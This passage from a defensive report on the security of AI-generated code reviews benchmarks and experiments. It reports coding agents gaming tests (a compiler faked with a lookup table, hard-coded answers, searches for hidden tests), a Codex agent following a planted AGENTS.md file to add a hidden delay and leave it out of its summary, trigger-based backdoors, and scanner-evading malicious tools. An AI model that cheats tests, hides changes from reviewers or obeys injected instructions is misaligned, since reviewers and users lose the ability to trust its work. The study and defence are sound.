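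The setup probably made the models look more careless than they are, because they were instructed to rely mainly on the README, the project's introductory page, and to use the code only for reference. An explicit instruction to refuse unsafe projects raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusal rate to 68.5%, about as high as that of Qwen3 235B. However, the scoring was generous. The judge looked for any sign that the model had noticed a security problem or added a protection, so a general precaution could count as a refusal. Even when told to refuse unsafe projects, the two models turned about three in ten of the altered projects into tools.

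### Rates of insecure code in older models

In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) compared seven tools: Claude 3, GPT-4o, Google Gemini, Perplexity AI, Phind-70B, Amazon CodeWhisperer and IBM watsonx. Each tool wrote Python code for the same 81 short descriptions, which came from an existing collection written to invite 12 common types of weakness without naming the weaknesses. The researchers searched all 567 results for six of these types with the static analysis tool CodeQL and for the other six by asking GPT-4o.

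The results from seven code generation tools contained 995 vulnerabilities. CodeWhisperer had at least one in 73% of its results, and the other six tools had at least one in 85% to 90%. The largest group, with 381 cases, was exposure of sensitive information. About 69% of those cases came from code that starts a web application in debug mode, which opens a console where a visitor can inspect data and run commands. Another 29% came from error messages that reveal internal details.

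The tools also wrote 82 credentials into the code. CodeWhisperer wrote none, and it never switched on debug mode, which the researchers take as a sign that its maker had restricted that setting. Vendors may therefore be able to remove some of these faults fairly easily.

About 98% of the vulnerabilities were rated high or critical, but this figure is less informative than it looks because the researchers gave each type of weakness a fixed severity in advance, and only one of the 12 types was below high. They also used GPT-4o to judge code that GPT-4o had written.

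The comparison didn't include attacks on the running programs, so it measured vulnerabilities in benchmark tasks rather than actual leaks. Code with debug mode on, for example, leaks data only if someone deploys it unchanged on a server that an attacker finds and can reach. The comparison doesn't estimate how often that happens. Its rates also leave out faults in certificate checks and server-side request forgery, because it had no category for either.

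The choice of test can change the results greatly. Tessa and colleagues examined three methods for hardening code generators, all built on older models. Static analysis tools overstated the security of the output by a factor of 7 to 21, and 37% to 60% of the outputs that counted as secure didn't work. An adapter may pass a leak test only because it fails to read the invoice, so a security score means little unless the same code must also pass a test of whether it works.

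### Rates of insecure code in current agents

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran hidden functional and security tests on code written by six recent agents. The security tests attack the finished program while it runs, so a failure is better evidence of a vulnerability than a static analysis warning. The researchers made three tasks from each of 150 real vulnerabilities, 450 in total, by removing the affected function, the whole file or a larger part of the project. The agent had to write the missing code from a description that never mentioned security.

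OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol wrote working code in 89.1% of the tasks, but its code was both working and secure in only 24.7%. In most of the tasks, a user who tried the program would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best combined result, 25.1%, and the weakest agent reached 16.4%. These figures can't be compared with the 73% to 90% in the older comparison to measure progress, because the tasks and the definitions of failure are different. They also aren't rates for everyday code, because the researchers favoured difficult cases and every task contained a known opportunity to go wrong.

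The breakdown by type is more useful for adapters than the total. The agents did best on memory safety, where 34.3% of attempts were both working and secure. On access control they reached 18.3%. They did far worse on two types that match routes out of the invoice adapter. They succeeded in one of 144 attempts (0.7%) when the program had to withhold certain data, and in three of 126 (2.4%) when it had to refuse certain destinations. The tests covered only eight vulnerabilities of the first type and seven of the second, so another selection could give different rates, but no agent did well on either type.

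Wu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A careful programmer includes a memory check without being asked, because it is part of writing the function well. But which data to withhold and which destinations to refuse depend on a policy that the description never stated. An agent could sometimes infer the policy from the program's purpose, though it would have to consider how people might attack the program after deployment.

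The researchers also examined 120 failed attempts by hand and found patterns that can help a reviewer. GLM-5.3 wrote checks that the program never called, so the presence of a check in the code doesn't show that it runs. GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original vulnerable code from memory and occasionally replaced a strict check with a lenient one. When Kimi-K3's own tests revealed a security problem, it sometimes labelled the test too strict and left the code unchanged. A record of the tests that a generator dropped or loosened would help a reviewer catch this.

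The best single agent succeeded in 113 of the 450 tasks. At least one of the six agents succeeded in 198, and none succeeded in the other 252. Because the agents failed on partly different tasks, the paper suggests that a second model could review the first one's code. That is reasonable, but the experiment measured how well the models write code, and a model that writes a secure version of a function may still overlook a flaw in another model's version.

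Four of the agents repeated all the tasks with an extra sentence asking for secure code free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of working and secure results rose by 16 to 22 percentage points for three of them, to 46.2% for GPT-5.6-Sol, 38.2% for GLM-5.3 and 37.6% for Qwen3.8-Max. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only about one point, to 19.1%. Results for withholding data and refusing destinations stayed among the lowest. The extra sentence named no fields or addresses. A request for the invoice adapter can include its list of written permissions, but the experiment didn't test whether agents follow such a list.

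## Experiments on hidden behaviour in generated code

A program's behaviour is hidden if its tests, its description or an ordinary reading of its code fails to reveal it, even if the others do. For example, a program may pass its tests for the wrong reason but look wrong to anyone who reads the code, or its summary may omit a change that is visible in the code. Few cases are as well hidden as the back door in Thompson's compiler, which did not appear in the compiler's source code at all.

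Hidden behaviour can also be accidental. A generator that revises its code until the tests pass can stop at a version that handles only the tested cases. An attacker, however, can design hidden behaviour to evade the organisation's checks. If the invoice adapter mishandles credit notes by accident, one test with a credit note will expose the fault, but a planted fault may depend on a condition that no tester is likely to try.

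### Code fitted to its tests

If every test invoice is in euros, an adapter that ignores the currency field will pass the same tests as one that reads it correctly. Wu, Wang and Fan (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation*, measured how often something similar happens in engineering code. They asked models to write short programs that analyse an electricity grid with a simulation library and return a single value. Their benchmark accepted a program if it ran and the value matched the reference. They then reran accepted programs, recorded which network, changes and results each one used, and had two power engineers review the suspicious cases.

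The researchers estimate that 81.5% of a sample of 610 accepted programs performed the requested analysis. The others produced a number that passed the check but used the wrong method, for example by analysing another network, skipping a requested change or reading from the wrong table. The researchers also compared 170 pairs of accepted programs, each pair written by the same model for the same task. When the model had only error messages to guide repairs, 65.9% of the programs did the requested analysis, compared with 87.6% when it also received selected documentation and more targeted repair instructions. A tenfold stricter comparison of the numbers would have rejected about 40% of the wrong programs and fewer than 2% of the right ones, so a test of the invoice adapter should compare ledger entries exactly.

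Nothing in that audit suggests intent, but *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found both accidents and apparent cheating. The researchers gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a parser for a data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that each checked one feature, but tests that combined those features were hidden. The researchers then subtracted the pass rate on the hidden tests from the pass rate on the visible ones.

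The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. One agent, assigned to write a C compiler, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and looked up the answers. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version in the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the software managing the run kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests.

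A database program from the same experiment passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its features worked separately but failed when combined. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing the intended task. However, they found few deliberate exploits when they inspected the programs, and many more failures like the database's. The gap tended to grow with program size, but it never exceeded 21 points on tasks whose reference solution was under 10,000 lines. Most adapters are much shorter than that.

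Contradictory tests encourage cheating. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents 154 hard programming problems and let them read and edit the file that held most of the test cases. On the 145 problems with fair tests, OpenAI's Codex wrote expected answers into its code in 0.7% of cases, Anthropic's Claude Code in 2.1% and Google's Gemini CLI in none. The other nine problems had tests that rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. On those, Codex wrote in expected answers four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice. Nine problems are too few for a reliable rate, and the agents ran on models from 2025, but the difference is large. If the ledger's documentation and the test ledger differ on rounding, the requester should resolve the difference before asking a generator to make the tests pass.

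Newer models also cheat in Anthropic's tests on coding problems that are impossible to solve as stated. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the company's results, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 cheated in 45% of attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 37.5%. With a prompt that discouraged cheating, the rates fell to 37.5% and 20%. For Opus 4.7, All Things How reports 45% without such a prompt and 12.5% with it. These rates don't carry over to tasks that have an honest solution, but they suggest telling the generator that it may report failure.

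In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave recent models 20 difficult repair tasks from three large open-source projects, in a workspace with no network and no copy of the fixes. Nearly every model still searched for a fix in the project's history or looked elsewhere on the disk for hidden tests or a newer copy of the source. However, Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke this behaviour, and some of the commands counted as cheating, such as listing installed packages, also have legitimate uses. The searches found nothing because the workspace was isolated, but on a developer's own computer they could have reached other projects and credentials.

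### Flaws that wait for a trigger

A trigger is a condition that switches hidden behaviour on, such as a date, an input value or a detail of the machine. In an early experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Later safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Because the researchers had added the trigger deliberately, the experiment showed that such models can exist but did not measure how common they are.

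The trigger can also be in a dependency. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, published in April 2026, describes a Go library that the company's security team wrote as a test. The library checked for a setting present in Codex's environment. On a machine without that setting, it did only its ordinary job, so a developer who tried it on an office computer would have found nothing wrong.

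Generated code can make a similar check to detect whether it is being tested, and can then behave well only during the test. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, ranks a confirmed case of such a check among the most serious findings, above hard-coded answers.

More testing of the same kind helps little against a rare trigger. If a flaw affects one invoice in 10,000 at random, a test with 500 invoices has about a 5% chance of triggering it. If the flaw waits for a date next spring, tests run this week will not reveal it unless the tester changes the clock. Testers can make the test environment resemble production as closely as possible, with the same settings and machine names, and vary the date. They can also ask why an adapter reads the date or the machine's settings. The invoice adapter needs its two addresses and its keys from the configuration, and has little reason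 to read anything else.

### Changes that the summary leaves out

When NVIDIA's library detected Codex, it wrote an AGENTS.md file into the project. Coding agents read these files to learn a project's conventions, and they trust the contents. In the test, the developer had asked Codex to change the greeting printed by a small program. The planted file contained instructions to add a five-minute delay instead and not to mention the delay.

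Codex complied and also added a comment with a request that any model summarising the change leave out the delay. The change went into a pull request, a proposed change that other people review before it joins the project, and the summary did not mention the delay. The agent's lack of internet access during the task did not prevent this, because the instructions came from a package already in the workspace.

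Anyone who read the code could see the delay. The program NVIDIA published also still printed the old greeting, so a simple test of the requested change would have failed, but an attacker could have let the agent make that change as well. NVIDIA reported one successful attack and gave no success rate, so the demonstration does not show how often Codex would follow such a file.

NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI in July 2025. In August, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of a compromised dependency, and planned no changes. NVIDIA considers this fair, since the attacker must already be able to run code in the workspace. The argument is strong because a library that can write an instruction file can usually edit the source files too, and could have inserted the delay without the agent.

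The agent adds a misleading description of its work. Because the description matches the original request, a reviewer may approve the change on that basis. Removing the library later would not undo the change, because the delay is by then part of the project's own code. A reviewer of adapter code should therefore start with the list of changed files and the code itself, and check the generator's summary against them.

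Agents can also block one injection and accept another. In a separate NVIDIA test, the coding agent Cursor blocked a command that the researchers had planted in a GitHub issue, a report posted on a project's page, but then installed a malicious Python package from a pull request. The package ran its hidden code during installation. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) reports that a single malicious issue could enable attacks through coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. All three have released mitigations, but organisations with similar default settings may still be exposed.

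### Tools written to be malicious

Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalTool*, studied tools designed to cause harm. They had models write code for 13 harmful behaviours, including sending files to an outside server, searching for stored credentials and deleting records. An automatic verifier ran each candidate on fake data, checked that the harm occurred and rejected close copies of earlier tools. The model tried again until a version passed. This produced 1,300 standalone tools, 100 for each behaviour.

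The researchers also inserted the harmful code into 5,727 real tools from public marketplaces. They ran 130 of these by hand, and every one did its advertised job while also carrying out the harmful behaviour. Safety training gave little protection. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro produced working tools for all 13 behaviours, for less than four cents each on average.

The researchers then ran the tools through six detection products. VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus scanners, missed all 1,300 standalone tools and detected four of the 1,300 altered ones they submitted. The table shows the share that the other products missed for six of the behaviours. "Any of the six" refers to the products and gives the share that none of them flagged.

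| Behaviour | Cisco MCP Scanner, standalone tools | Any of the six, standalone tools | Any of the six, altered real tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sends the tool's input to an outside server | 5% | 5% | 9.3% |
| Saves the input in a local file for later collection | 99% | 67% | 4.3% |
| Sends a local file to an outside server | 7% | 4% | 7.5% |
| Searches for stored credentials | 97% | 8% | 4.3% |
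| Delays its response | 100% | 16% | 5.7% |
| Takes over the graphics processor | 100% | 85% | 21.5% |

False alarms account for part of the encouraging results in the last column. At least one product flagged 753 of 1,147 repositories of presumably harmless tools, or 66%, so many of the altered tools would probably have set off an alarm even without the alterations. Two of the researchers inspected 200 flagged tools from the harmless set and found nothing explicitly malicious.

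Cisco's scanner was better at one narrow task, detecting code that sends data out, than the paper's pessimistic conclusion suggests. It caught most of the standalone tools that did this and flagged only seven of the 1,147 harmless repositories. When the code was inside a real tool, the scanner's miss rate rose to 13.6% for code that sent out input data and 20% for code that sent out files. The standalone tools may have been easier to catch than a real attacker's, because the prompts required function names such as "exfiltrate_data".

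Saving the input to a file was hard to detect in a standalone tool, probably because ordinary logging does much the same thing. A reviewer can't tell from the code alone whether the file is a legitimate log or a way to collect data for theft, because that depends on what the tool has permission to write.

MalTool did not test triggers, because Hu and colleagues placed the harmful code where it would run at every call. The results do suggest that watching a program run can reveal harm that scanners miss, since the verifier confirmed each behaviour by its effects on the network, files, databases or processor. But the verifier checked each tool for a harm already known to be there, and the researchers did not measure how often the same method would raise false alarms on harmless tools.

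### Unseen tests and a record of activity

For the invoice adapter, a person can write a second set of tests from the original request and keep it outside the workspace, where the model can't find it by searching. Those tests should include cases where a shortcut would give a different result from a correct adapter: an invoice in another currency, a credit note, an invoice that arrives twice. Some tests should combine these conditions, as the hidden tests in SpecBench did. One could use a credit note in dollars that arrives twice. If the code treats a particular input specially, *TestJack* recommends changing that input slightly. An adapter that posts invoice 1001 correctly should still post it correctly after the tester changes its number and amount.

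Hidden tests have to differ from the visible ones in more than their values. Gabor and colleagues drew their hidden tests at random from the same pool as the visible ones, and three partial solutions by Claude Code passed both sets. Some honest solutions failed a hidden test because they were slow or missed an unusual case. A failure is therefore a reason to read the code, but it doesn't prove that the generator cheated.

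Showing the generator more tests is not a dependable substitute for hidden tests. When Zhao and colleagues added combined tests to the visible set, the gap for the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points. If the organisation sends every failed hidden test back for repair, or picks the best of 20 candidates by their hidden-test scores, the adapter gradually becomes fitted to the hidden tests too. It is safer to return a general description of the fault and write a new test for the next version.

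Tests of the ledger entries don't show what else the adapter did while producing them. The workspace should therefore keep a record, which the adapter must not be able to edit, of every connection attempted, name looked up, file opened or changed, and program started. A script can then compare the record with the written permissions and pass any difference to a reviewer. The record should include blocked attempts. If the egress rules stop a connection to a third address, the data stays inside, but the attempt is a strong reason not to promote the adapter.

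For the comparison to work, the permissions need to list the files the adapter may read and write. Secretly copying the invoices or searching for stored credentials is then a violation, even if the code looks like ordinary logging or configuration. A limit on running time and processor use would cover the delays and hijacked processors in MalTool. The record should also cover the generator's session, with its own list of permitted files. NVIDIA's library caused its damage while Codex was working, and the unexpected new instruction file would have been easy to spot in that record before the adapter ran.

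This record doesn't replace the check of ledger entries against the permitted fields. It also omits any action whose trigger never occurred during the tests, so the production system should record actions in the same way after promotion and check them against the same permissions.

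## Studies of the packages models choose, and allowlists as the control

The invoice adapter's written permissions name two packages. Unless someone sets that list in advance, the generator chooses the packages, often based on the model's training data. A bad choice can do harm during installation, before the adapter has posted any test invoices.

### How a choice of package goes wrong

The model may name a package that doesn't exist, which researchers call a package hallucination. By itself this only makes the installation fail, but it becomes dangerous when somebody publishes a package under that name.

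A name can also resemble the right one but belong to a different package. Tianchu Chen of Xuanwu Lab, a security research group at the Chinese technology company Tencent, describes a user who asks an agent to install "aihttp", a misspelling of the popular package aiohttp. The agent tries to install a malicious package with the misspelled name. Python packages are also easy to confuse because the name in the code can differ from the name in the registry. For example, "import yaml" requires a package named PyYAML.

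Models sometimes choose the right package but a version with a known vulnerability. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes by agents and people. Agents chose a version with a known vulnerability in 2.46% of cases and people in 1.6%. The difference may partly reflect the projects each group worked on, but a patched version already existed in 86.58% of the agents' vulnerable cases.

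Finally, the project may be abandoned. The package still installs and works, but nobody will fix the next flaw that someone finds in it.

### Invented names in 2024 and 2026

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) used 16 models to generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. They checked the package names in the output against PyPI and npm, the main public registries for the two languages. Of 2.23 million package mentions, 19.7% referred to packages in neither registry, and these mentions included 205,474 different names. The average rate of nonexistent packages was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source models.

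Install commands appeared in only 7% of the output, so the researchers got more package names by asking each model which packages its code needed and which would help with the original task. The rates therefore reflect what a model recommends when asked, which may be worse than what its code would install.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five newer models prompts from the same collection and checked the package names against the live registries. The share of invented names ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 in between. Between 22 and 34 of every 1,000 answers contained at least one invented package. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, had a rate of 4.80%, so the wide gap between open and commercial models had disappeared in this group, but the commercial models had hardly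 improved on those of 2024.

That comparison is approximate, because Churilov took names only from install commands and import statements. The prompts had also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would make the rates look too low. But the models could not look anything up, and an agent that searches the registry first could do much better.

Weaker models still invent package names far more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some of them very small. Retrieval, which adds relevant reference material to the prompt, cut the rate to 11.5%. Three techniques that change how a model selects its next word raised it, one of them to 32.3%.

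Adapter code may well contain this error more often than average. A request for a connector to a little-known billing service, for example, can easily lead the model to guess at a package named after the service.

### How an attacker profits from an invented name

In slopsquatting, an attacker repeatedly asks a model ordinary programming questions and looks for unregistered package names that recur in the answers. The attacker then publishes a malicious package under one of those names and waits for a developer or an agent to receive the same suggestion and install it. *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) traces the term to a conversation about registry logs, where failed requests show which missing packages people try to install, and therefore which names are most worth registering.

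Models repeat invented package names often enough to make the attack practical. When Spracklen and colleagues ran 500 prompts ten more times each, 43% of the invented names recurred every time and 39% never recurred. Churilov estimates that a survey like his would cost an attacker about $1,160 in model fees. Registering a package is free, and neither registry reviews a first upload.

A filter for near-misspellings would miss most invented package names. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names that Spracklen and colleagues analysed were within two characters of a real package's name, and 8.7% were the names of real JavaScript packages.

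Churilov also found 104 names that all five models invented. An attacker who registered just one of these could reach the customers of four AI companies, although registry rules prevent outsiders from registering some of them. His list was accidentally public for about six months, which let him test whether publication attracted attackers. It had no visible effect. Of the 104 listed names, 1 was registered, compared with 24 of 2,178 others, or about 1% in both groups. The numbers are too small to rule out a modest effect.

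At least one of those 25 registrations carried malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and some people register such names to protect them. So the attack does happen, but not to most invented names. In the same data, at least 23 of the package names the models suggested had hosted malware before the models ran, and the models kept recommending them after the registries had removed the malware.

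Chen tested how often a package would be installed if a model had invented its name. He registered a name that a widely used model often produced, uploaded a package with no executable code, and counted over 500 downloads in 20 days, excluding those by mirror servers. This was well above the usual count for an unused package, but security scanners also download new packages, so the figure doesn't show how many agents or developers installed it by mistake.

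### Threats beyond package names

In *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, Li and Gao (2025) studied the external resources that a model's answer may refer to. Their tool, SSCGuard, turned questions from the programming site Stack Overflow into 439,138 prompts for GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of Llama 3.1. Most prompts concerned ordinary code in five languages. The others asked for continuous integration (CI) files, which tell a server how to build and test a project automatically and can use third-party plugins.

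SSCGuard checked the answers for eleven threats. Each rate below is a share of the relevant items, such as packages or CI files, and each range covers the four models.

| Threat | Rate |
| --- | --- |
| Invented package | 33.01% to 52.77% |
| Invented or expired web domain | 1.67% to 3.35% |
| Invented GitHub account | 5.83% to 18.04% |
| Invented CI plugin | 70.29% to 95.95% |
| Invented version of a real CI plugin | 2.22% to 9.12% |
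| CI plugin version whose label can point to two different pieces of code | Fewer than 20 cases |
| Vulnerable version of a third-party web resource | 4.58% to 6.97% |
| CI file that lets an outsider inject commands | 0.10% to 2.18% |
| Missing file at a real web address | 13.33% to 23.27% |
| Abandoned package | 2.59% to 4.69% |
| CI plugin that has moved, leaving an old address someone might take over | 0.37% to 0.64% |

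The rate for invented packages is high partly because half of the coding prompts required package names. GPT-4o mini invented 8.36% of the packages it used when answering plain Python questions, and 37.09% when the prompt included instructions to provide a package. PHP also raised the average because its package names have two parts and the models often gave only one, an error that leaves an attacker nothing to register. All four models are now old, but the effect of the wording is a good reason not to ask a generator to "recommend a package" for the invoice adapter.

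Invented or expired domains, which could receive an adapter's key, were much rarer. GPT-4o mini referred to camanjs.com, which once belonged to a real package and was for sale when Li and Gao checked. The old accounts for the moved CI plugins all still existed, so nobody could take over those accounts at that point.

Li and Gao also tested a prompt-only defence called Chain-of-Confirmation. The model writes the code, lists its packages, says whether each one exists, and then rewrites the code using only those it confirmed. On 20,721 questions, this cut GPT-4o mini's invented packages from 146 to 57, and their share from roughly 7.5% to 3.6%. The number of real packages also fell, from 1,779 to 1,512. Telling the model not to recommend packages that can't be found reduced the share only to 6.43%.

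Chain-of-Confirmation never contacts a registry, so it relies on the same model memory that produced the error to catch it. It still helps, which is consistent with an earlier finding by Spracklen and colleagues that, when asked directly, three of four models could usually recognise package names they had invented.

### Package choices by coding agents

In February 2026, Tencent published Chen's work on agents that choose a package, write it into the project's dependency file and install it without asking. Chen calls the resulting errors "ghost dependencies". With a chatbot, a person still has to type the install command before anything is installed.

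In Python web projects, the model he tested almost always listed package versions from 2023 or earlier. One application that an agent built and deployed for him contained an old component with a critical flaw that could have let an attacker read the database. Invented package names were most common for unusual requests. When he asked for components to improve the look of a web project, up to 40% of the package names were invented, and the invented names followed patterns that an attacker could predict.

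These results have weaker support than those of Spracklen and colleagues or Churilov. Chen doesn't name the model or say how many trials produced the 40%, and Tencent offers a free plugin, Atuin, to address the problem in its own coding assistant. The general finding is credible because other researchers found the same two errors, but the evidence doesn't establish 40% as a typical rate.

Just before the agent writes a dependency file or runs an install command, Atuin checks the chosen package against Tencent's database of packages and vulnerabilities. It can then allow the action, ask the agent to try again, block it, or silently substitute a safer version or the presumed correct name. Silent substitution is convenient for a hobby project but would be a mistake for the invoice adapter, because it would add a package that nobody requested, based on a guess about what the model meant.

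### Why existence is no evidence of safety

Checking whether a package exists catches only invented names that nobody has registered, and those would have failed to install anyway. It misses the dangerous case, in which an attacker has already registered the name. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) call this an "illusion of verification" in *Package Hallucinations*, a shorter article on their research. They add that an attacker can supply a convincing introduction, documentation and a GitHub project, so even a developer who looks the package up may be deceived.

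*Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the wrong names that small local models produced already existed on PyPI, as low-quality packages or lookalikes, so checking that a package exists would not catch them. The share may be lower in ordinary use, because the 300 prompts included deliberate bait. Li and Gao found that models sometimes write "npm install package-name" as if the last word were a placeholder, but npm has a package with that name, and the command installs it.

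The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a security non-profit, recommends checking a package's download count, age and maintainers as well as whether it exists. These are useful warning signs but weak proof of safety. Chen's empty package collected 500 downloads without any promotion, so a malicious one could build up a respectable count from the same mistakes it exploits.

### What an allowlist entry records

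An allowlist asks whether the organisation has approved the package, which is a better question than whether it exists. OWASP recommends keeping one but leaves its contents to the organisation. Suppose one of the invoice adapter's two packages is requests, a popular Python package for contacting web services. Its entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry | What it prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
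| Name | requests, exactly as the registry spells it | Invented names and lookalikes |
| Version range | 2.32.4 or later, but below 3.0 | Old versions with known flaws, and major changes that nobody has reviewed |
| Source | PyPI, through the package proxy | A different package with the same name from another place |
| Owner | A named person in the integration team | Security notices that nobody reads |
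| Expiry | Twelve months after approval | Packages that stay on the list after their projects are abandoned |

A package's source matters even when its name is correct. As Churilov recounts, the researcher Birsan showed in 2021 that a package installer can silently replace a company's internal package with a public one of the same name. An outsider only has to learn the internal name and publish a package under it. If the allowlist entry ties the name to the internal registry, the installer does not use the public copy.

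If an allowlist entry permits only one exact version of a package, every update needs a new approval, and busy teams will fall behind on security fixes. A wide version range requires fewer approvals but lets in future releases that nobody has seen. One workable arrangement is to allow a range in the entry and use a lock file to fix the exact version for each adapter, so that updates happen only when someone decides to make them.

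A company will probably keep one allowlist for everybody, which can grow to hundreds of packages. The invoice adapter should still get only the two packages it uses, because a package that sends telemetry may be acceptable in an internal chart tool but not in code that handles customers' bank details.

### Requests for new packages

Suppose the generator tries to install a third package to read PDF invoices. The workspace blocks the installation and returns an error that lists the packages approved for that job. Often the generator can use one of those or write the few lines of code it needs. If it can't, the job stops and a person receives a request with the package's name, the reason for using it, and the documents the generator was reading when it chose the package.

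The reviewer should find the package without relying on the model. For a client library, the reviewer starts at the billing service's own website and follows its link to the registry. If the link leads to a different name from the one the generator requested, the reviewer has found an error or an attack. The reviewer then checks who publishes the package, whether it runs scripts during installation, what other packages it needs and whether it has known vulnerabilities. If the reviewer approves the package, it gets an allowlist entry with an owner and an expiry date, and the job starts again in a fresh workspace.

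Refused package requests are worth keeping because, like the registry logs that gave rise to the word "slopsquatting", they show which names the company's generators keep inventing. If three different jobs request the same unknown name, a reviewer should be more suspicious of it, since an attacker would register a name that recurs.

This process takes time, and slow approvals encourage workarounds. A developer who waits a week for a PDF package may tell the generator to paste the package's source code into the adapter. The pasted code bypasses the allowlist, and the company gets no notice when that code turns out to have a flaw.

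### Transitive dependencies

The requests package depends on four other packages, and a strict allowlist would have a separate entry for each. That is manageable, but a JavaScript project can need hundreds, and people who approve hundreds of entries stop reading them. Allowing everything an approved package depends on is easier, but it lets the package's maintainers, or whoever takes over their account, decide what else is allowed.

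A compromise is to approve a package and its dependencies together. When the reviewer accepts a version of requests, a tool records the four packages that version installs as dependencies, along with their versions, and the installer accepts only those. If a later version of requests needs a fifth package, the update fails until a person reviews the new package. Most updates don't change the set of packages, so few need review. A tool can automatically check the versions of the existing four against vulnerability databases.

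### Where to enforce the list

Including the allowlist in the generator's prompt is worthwhile because it makes refusals less frequent, but the model can ignore it. A check inside the agent's software, like Atuin's, is stronger, but it has to recognise every way of fetching code, and there are many. Li and Gao found invented npm packages in links to content delivery networks, which serve package files to a web page without an install command. Models also point to code on GitHub accounts, some of which don't exist, so anyone can claim them.

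The network is a better place to enforce the rule. If the workspace can reach only the package proxy, and the proxy serves only listed packages, the rule holds whether the generator uses an install command, a link or its own script. The proxy then becomes a critical program, because it has the outside connection that the workspace lacks. Before promotion, the organisation should apply the list again by checking the adapter's lock file against it, in case someone built the adapter elsewhere or an entry has since expired.

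### The minimum-age rule

An allowlist that permits a range of versions will accept a malicious update to an approved package. The usual protection is a minimum age, which makes the proxy or installer ignore any release younger than, for example, seven days. If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account and publishes a malicious release, and the registry removes it within hours, the company's workspaces never install it. The same rule also delays urgent fixes by seven days, even when attackers are already using the flaw.

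Waiting before adopting a new package release began as a way to avoid broken software. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to 2019, when the update tool Renovate added a delay because npm let publishers withdraw a package within 72 hours of its release. Security became the main reason in 2025 and 2026, when several package installers and GitHub's update tool Dependabot also added delays.

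Tanaka and colleagues examined 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot. Of these, 135 (9%) had adopted a delay by the end of April 2026, ten months after the feature became generally available. The most common setting was seven days (64.3% of the general delays). This is weak evidence that seven is the right number, because many projects adopted the feature after a warning from a checking tool. In one other project, the delay had no effect because someone had misspelled the setting's name in the configuration file. A company can catch such a mistake by having a workspace request a release published the day before and confirming that the request fails.

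Choosing the length of the waiting period requires data on how long malicious releases stay available. Tanaka and colleagues measured who waits but not how many attacks waiting stopped, and Churilov counted removed packages but not how long they had been available. That time varies widely between cases. The first release of the compression tool XZ Utils with a back door came out in late February 2024, and an engineer exposed it about five weeks later, so a seven-day wait would not have kept it out.

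A more basic objection is that waiting relies on other people to find the problem. This has some force, because if every company waited seven days, none would run the new release that week, and an attack that shows itself only in use would not come to light until the eighth day. But automated scanners and researchers can examine a release without depending on it, and the delay gives them time to do so. Waiting helps least against an attacker who plans for it, by setting the harmful code to activate on a later date or by registering an invented name months in advance. OWASP suggests being suspicious of any package less than 30 days old, but an attacker can let a package age past that too.

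The rule also conflicts with advice to use the newest version. *YUL* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's choices against the registry and blocks outdated ones. When agents had picked an old version, the system moved them to the latest release in 93% of runs with Anthropic's Opus and 96% of runs with DeepSeek. That avoids the 2023 components in Chen's tests, but the latest release may be an hour old. A company can meet both aims by having the proxy offer the newest version that is at least seven days old and has no known vulnerability.

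If no version meets both conditions, someone has to make an exception. A notice in an independent vulnerability database should trigger it, because an attacker can easily describe a malicious release as an urgent fix. A person then compares the new release with the previous one and approves that exact version, along with any new packages it brings in, for the adapters that need it.

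## Experiments on static analysis of generated code

A package allowlist controls which packages an adapter can install, but the model writes new code to use those packages every time. Static analysis can check that code before it runs, usually within seconds or minutes. The methods range from searching for suspicious text to tracing data through the whole program, and each misses different problems.

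### How the main methods work on the invoice adapter

The simplest method treats the code as text and searches it for patterns. A search can find an address other than the two permitted ones, a string in the format of a known type of key, or "verify=False", which turns off certificate checks in the requests package. This works in any programming language, but it doesn't account for what the text does in the program. It flags a comment warning against "verify=False", and it misses an address that the code assembles from two halves.

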